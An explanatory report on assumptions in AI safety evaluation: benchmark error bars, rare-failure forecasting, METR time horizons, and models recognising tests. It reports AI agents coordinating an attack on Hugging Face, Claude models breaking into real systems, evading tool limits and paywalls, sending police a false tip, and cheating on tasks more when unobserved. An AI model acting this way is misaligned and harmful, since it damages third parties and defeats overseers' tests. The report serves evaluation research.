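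Gradual disempowerment, a threat model from Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how humans could lose power without any AI system breaking a rule. Levine summarizes it as two trends. First, competition pushes people to delegate to systems they do not understand, because those who refuse fall behind. An example is a trading program that makes money for reasons its creators cannot explain. Second, companies, armies and governments have served human interests partly because they consist of humans, so their goals may drift as AI agents replace the staff.

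The July incident is not evidence for this, because it was sudden and plainly unauthorized. Testing single models cannot rule it out either, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Researchers would have to measure how much influence people keep over institutions, which takes years, and many things besides AI affect that influence.

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo drops the boundary between AI systems and the people who use them. Safety researchers usually separate misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, from misalignment, where an AI system does harm on its own. Ngo argues that once AI systems are agents, misusing one means telling it to act by itself. After that first instruction, the two cases look much the same.

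The technical defences also overlap, because developers can use similar methods to look for a hidden change of behaviour whether an attacker planted it or it arose in training. Ngo proposes studying "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Researchers would not first have to determine who is in charge of such a group.

OpenAI's experience partly supports him. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company writes that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of misaligned models. It also believes that its existing monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if that monitoring had been running on these tests. The alarm would have been just as useful if a person had ordered the attack.

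But the origin of an attack affects how to prevent the next one. A company can ban a customer who attacks, but here OpenAI had to change how it trains its own models. The agents were also working to pass a test, not to seize power, so Ngo's definition of a coalition does not quite cover them.

### When copies act as one

A defender of the single-agent assumption can reply that copies with the same weights may still behave like one agent, because they have the same tendencies and make many of the same mistakes.

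Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will betray, because betraying scores 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the other does. A copy that expects the other to reason exactly as it does will cooperate, because it expects 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it betrays. Demski and Garrabrant note that the answer depends on where the agent draws the boundary around "yourself".

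Levine describes a program that draws this boundary explicitly by cooperating only with opponents whose code is identical to its own. Two copies of it always cooperate, and no opponent can exploit it. Running copies of a language model are less alike. They have the same weights, but each has received different instructions and messages, which can change what it does.

The July agents sometimes came close to acting as a single agent. More than 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. They often understood very short messages from each other, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with related tasks. METR did not notice any agents free-riding on the others' work.

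The agents were still far from acting as a single agent. Some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, which a single agent would not need to do.

The single-agent assumption is cautious for some decisions but not for others. If a developer wants one copy of a model to guard another, it is safer to assume that the two will act as one, and the developer should add a different kind of check. After an attack, it is safer to assume there are many agents, because stopping the leaders may leave hundreds of others running.

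## Test questions treated as a random sample of real use

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare AI models. If a model gets 80% of a coding benchmark right, a company might expect it to handle about 80% of its own programmers' requests. That follows only if the questions resemble a random sample of those requests, the marking reflects what the programmers need, and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it (the subject of the next section). If the results on different questions aren't independent, the score is also less precise than it looks.

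### Related questions

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a benchmark's questions are random draws from an endless imaginary supply of similar ones, and the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole supply. If the model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of that estimate is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value about 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points and the range is 77.5% to 82.5%.

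Now suppose the 1,000 questions are about 100 passages of text, with ten questions on each. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions from the same group:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so there are 9,000 terms. If answers about the same passage have a correlation of 1/3, the average term is 0.16/3 and the sum is 480. Dividing by n², a million, gives 0.00048, which is three times SE² (0.00016). The total is four times SE², so the error bar doubles, and the range is now 75% to 85%. The 1,000 questions contain as much information as 250 independent ones.

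The effect is just as large on some real benchmarks. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the correction multiplied its standard error by 1.88. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05, so those questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

Asking a model the same questions many times can't replace adding more questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only 42%. A comparison of two models is more precise when both answer the same questions and an analyst subtracts their scores question by question. If each model has a standard error of 1.26 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way reduces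 the standard error of the difference from 1.79 points to 1.26.

The clustered formula gives a more realistic error bar, but Miller did not test whether it predicts scores on new questions. It still assumes that the groups of questions are random draws from the right population. The rebuilt ImageNet test showed that a small departure from this assumption can shift scores far more than sampling error does.

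### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For dangerous behaviour, a developer needs to know how often it could happen among millions of uses, even if it never happened in testing. If a model fails at a rate p, it will pass n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

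because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would then fail about 100 times a day.

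In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. They call the chance of compliance the request's elicitation probability. A developer can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word, without waiting for a harmful answer.

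Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c),

where C and c are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so one query in 10,000 should reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. The developer may have seen no harmful answers at all, yet can forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that works about one time in ten.

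The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the dangerous mistake, so this is good evidence for modelling the tail separately. The forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for the log-normal curve.

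The formula comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs, and holds only far enough into the tail, which a small test may not reach. Both the 3/n rule and the tail forecast also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. In this experiment they did, because an AI model wrote all of them from the same instructions. A real attacker who learns from each refusal would not send random draws from that distribution.

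### Benchmarks and the abilities they are named after

A benchmark may be called a test of reasoning but mostly measure something else, such as memory for similar problems. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers warn that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and bad policy, and they offer a checklist for people who build benchmarks. The review cannot show whether benchmarks that follow the checklist are better at predicting performance in real use.

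Levine describes an imaginary AI tool for proving inequalities. It scores well because its benchmark is full of short problems that follow a template, but a mathematician needs it for one hard step in a longer proof. It may also return a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one she intended. Adding thousands of template problems to the benchmark would shrink the score's error bar but fix neither issue.

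### METR's time horizon

METR tries to express a model's ability as a single number that people can interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, they fitted the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

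OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. METR had few very long tasks, and it had only guesses of how long people would take on many of them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

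On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

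The exact horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In another note, METR (2026) explains that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at very hard tasks. The improvement flattens the agent's curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot flatten at one end alone.

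The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend seems more reliable than any single horizon.

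METR's curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI agents as the logarithm of the time they take humans rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

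### A half-life for AI agents

Many users need an agent that succeeds far more than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out how short a task must be for that. Suppose a task consists of many small steps, and failing any of them ruins the whole attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time, then

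chance of success = 2^(−t/h).

Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The task length for 99% success is h × ln 0.99/ln 0.5, or about h/69.

The formula roughly fitted the early data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The formula fitted human results poorly. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but people completed more than 20% of them.

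In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve from survival statistics, the Weibull curve, in which

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. A constant hazard corresponds to k = 1, and a smaller k means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and every model's was significantly below 1.

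The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their predictions differ at high success rates. The table gives the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could complete at each of two success rates.

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 12.9 hours | 35 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

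Ord reports an even larger gap at a 99% success rate, where the fitted METR and Weibull curves differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. More tests of the same kind would not settle this quickly. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator needs about 300 independent successes in a row to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on tasks of one length. Before the November update, METR had only about 230 tasks across all lengths.

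The shape of the curve also does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's hazard stays constant during each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If it had the same hazard on every task, that rate would imply 3.6% of ten-hour tasks, but the agent completes 25%, nearly all of them of the easier kind.

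METR's tasks do vary in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Zhao therefore looked at repeated attempts. If each task has a constant hazard, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, two attempts at a task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. For the leading models in METR's newer data, the matching task was typically only 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. But this evidence is fragile, because when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models differed clearly from a constant hazard.

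Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these calculations, that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. In chains of simple arithmetic, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. A second model showed an even larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. These were artificial exercises, not software projects, but they show that a long task can be harder from the beginning, which success rates for whole tasks usually cannot reveal.

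### Tasks from real work

Developers can avoid some of these assumptions by testing models on the work they want done. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's own index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR's update included tasks that require more judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

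Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. METR had not measured the models involved, so Naam used estimates of their horizons based on Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the extrapolation, but METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

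These comparisons show that benchmarks can overstate how useful a model will be. None involved using one month's sample of real work to forecast the next month's results, so they don't show how well such a sample predicts later performance. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can make test queries more realistic but cannot account for later changes in what people ask.

A company could run that check itself. If staff marked 400 randomly chosen requests, they would know the model's success rate on that month's work to within about five percentage points. The estimate would be less precise if many of the requests came from the same project. Staff could then mark another 400 a month later to see how far the rate had moved.

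## Models assumed to behave the same when tested

A company that samples its own staff's requests learns how a model behaves in real use. Most safety tests take place before release, in situations that the testers have made up. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of such tests, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains. The comparison is only useful if

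P(bad behaviour | test) = P(bad behaviour | use),

meaning that bad behaviour is equally likely in both settings. But a language model may react to being tested, much as the walkers on the Millennium Bridge reacted to its movement.

Suppose a model takes a share r of tests for tests, and also takes a share f of real conversations for tests. It behaves badly at a rate b when it believes a situation is real and at a rate b′ when it believes it is in a test. Then

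rate under test = rb′ + (1 − r)b,

rate in use = fb′ + (1 − f)b,

and the second rate minus the first is (r − f)(b − b′).

With r = 90%, f = 10%, b = 1% and b′ = 0.01%, the model behaves badly in 0.11% of tests and 0.90% of real conversations. A developer relying on the tests would expect about 1,100 incidents in a million real conversations, but there would be about 9,000. Running more tests would reduce the sampling error, but the estimate would still converge to 0.11%. If the model recognized 99% of tests, the estimate would be about 45 times too low.

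The gap is zero if the model cannot tell tests from real use (r = f), or if it can tell but acts the same way (b = b′). If it behaves worse when it suspects a test, the gap is negative and the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The formula does not include how often the model mentions that it might be in a test, although this is easier to count than the quantities the formula does include.

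### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out what diesel cars emit on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over set routes in California. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and tested two of the three on rollers in a state laboratory.

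WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. Both models had passed the official test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected the official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it.

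A laboratory could have repeated the official test on Volkswagen's cars a thousand times without finding the problem. The engineers found it by measuring the cars in ordinary driving, without needing to know anything about the software. Volkswagen built that software to cheat, whereas a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. The case therefore shows how much behavior can differ between tests and real use, but it is little evidence of how often this happens with AI models.

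### Whether models can recognize a test

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall, and the top score on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools, was 0.95. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

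*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone needed the answer for a real task, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

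If the scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.89 can recognize about 81% of tests while mistaking 19% of real conversations for tests. With b and b′ as before, the test would then understate the rate of bad behaviour by a factor of about four.

These scores depend on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the second benchmark than on the first, and questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUC by up to 0.08. Every model also rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, so models that seem to recognize a test may partly be recognizing a writing style.

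The models were also asked directly whether they were being tested. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how often models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers can check whether a model distinguishes tests from real use without asking it, by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. These models therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but a probe cannot show whether a model uses it.

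### Whether models mention it

Developers often measure the share of a model's answers or written reasoning that mentions it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that this share rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

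Models that do not reason in writing mention testing less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognize tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned testing about as often in most safety tests as in response to real prompts, but it warns that the absence of such mentions is no evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

A rising count can mislead too. Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. According to an unofficial summary of its system card, *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

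For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked at internal states instead. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

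| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could include cases where the model took more care over an answer and cases where it dropped a harmful plan. The figure also comes from audit scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in real conversations.

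### Whether behaviour changes

Researchers can test for an effect by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, describes an example in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that b is higher than b′ for that model.

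*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect of steering on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction between models.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt also stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the attempts without the extra line, in which case the full effect of believing it is being tested is larger than 27 points. But peralice did the work in a couple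 of days, chose the comparison that seemed most telling, and calls the results very tentative.

Many results, including those for Fable 5.1, support the opposite view, that awareness of being tested makes little difference. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test. Upstox reports that the company did not think this was hiding important problems.

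The best evidence for this view comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study by Hsu and Arnesen (2026). It compared what agents do when they run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Stating the correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from stating a wrong one. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were also the ones that most often named a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

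This is a problem for both the formula and the fear behind it. The formula uses one value of b′ for every test that a model recognizes, but a model that thinks a test measures speed may proceed despite a warning that would have stopped it if it had thought the test measured caution. To correct a test result, a developer therefore needs to know what the model thinks the test is for.

Hsu and Arnesen's result is good evidence about common mistakes but weaker evidence about rare ones. If b = 1% and b′ = 0.01%, 100 attempts of each kind would produce about one failure at the first rate and none at the second, so the two conditions would look the same.

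### Tests that were not sealed off

Testers have also assumed that nothing a model does in a test can affect the outside world. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

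The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly convinced itself that everything around it was staged. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 realized in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this never led it to stop. A newer research model stopped once it realized that its target was real.

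Anthropic later found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million transcripts for more, but found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The incidents still made the company less certain about its models. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

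The error here was the opposite of Volkswagen's. Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse because of it. If a model does the same after release, f matters as much as r, because the model could cause harm whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test.

Testers sometimes connected a test to the internet on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did in a hacking exercise for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

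The problem is not limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four types of unintended action by Claude models:

- running commands on an outside server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
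- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

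Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had already introduced a classifier that monitors test runs as they happen. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that, after the October findings, the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

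This makes the tests safer but less like real use, where agents often have internet access. It may also make it easier for models to recognize that they are being tested. In July, Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

### Better estimates

Building tests from real conversations is one way to shrink r − f. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took recent conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write its own replies. They measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways, and all three rates were within 2.6 times the rate in real use, far closer than in traditional tests.

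Suppose a model takes 1% of real conversations and 2.6% of simulated ones for tests. With b = 1% and b′ = 0.01%, the simulation would underestimate the rate of bad behaviour by less than 2%, which would be close enough for most purposes. In the first example, the underestimate was almost 90%.

The method works best for ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks from staff members' real use of a coding agent and runs them in the test environment, to separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better engineering can remove suspicion caused by the environment, but suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not do yet. OpenAI also cautions that people now use AI so differently that older public conversations may not reveal the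 same failures.

Measuring behaviour in real use, as the engineers did with the Volkswagens, avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Only with such data could Hsu and Arnesen's study show the surprising result that the tests made the models look worse than they were. OpenAI has begun to track this gap between tests and real use. But the data arrive only once people are using the model, which is too late to prevent a failure that does great harm the first time.

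Steering lets a developer estimate b before release. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a check of this method on a model that researchers had trained to add certain notes to its code in tests but not in real use. When they steered it towards believing it was in real use, it added fewer notes, as it should have. Steering also changed the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by revealing misbehaviour that the ordinary test had missed. It is uncertain how much of that misbehaviour would occur in real use, because weakening a pattern linked to fake content could affect more than the model's beliefs about testing.

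Developers can also try to make b and b′ equal, so that it no longer matters whether a model recognizes a test. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and allow it to say that it suspects a test. To check whether such training has worked, a developer still has to compare how the model behaves in tests and in real use.
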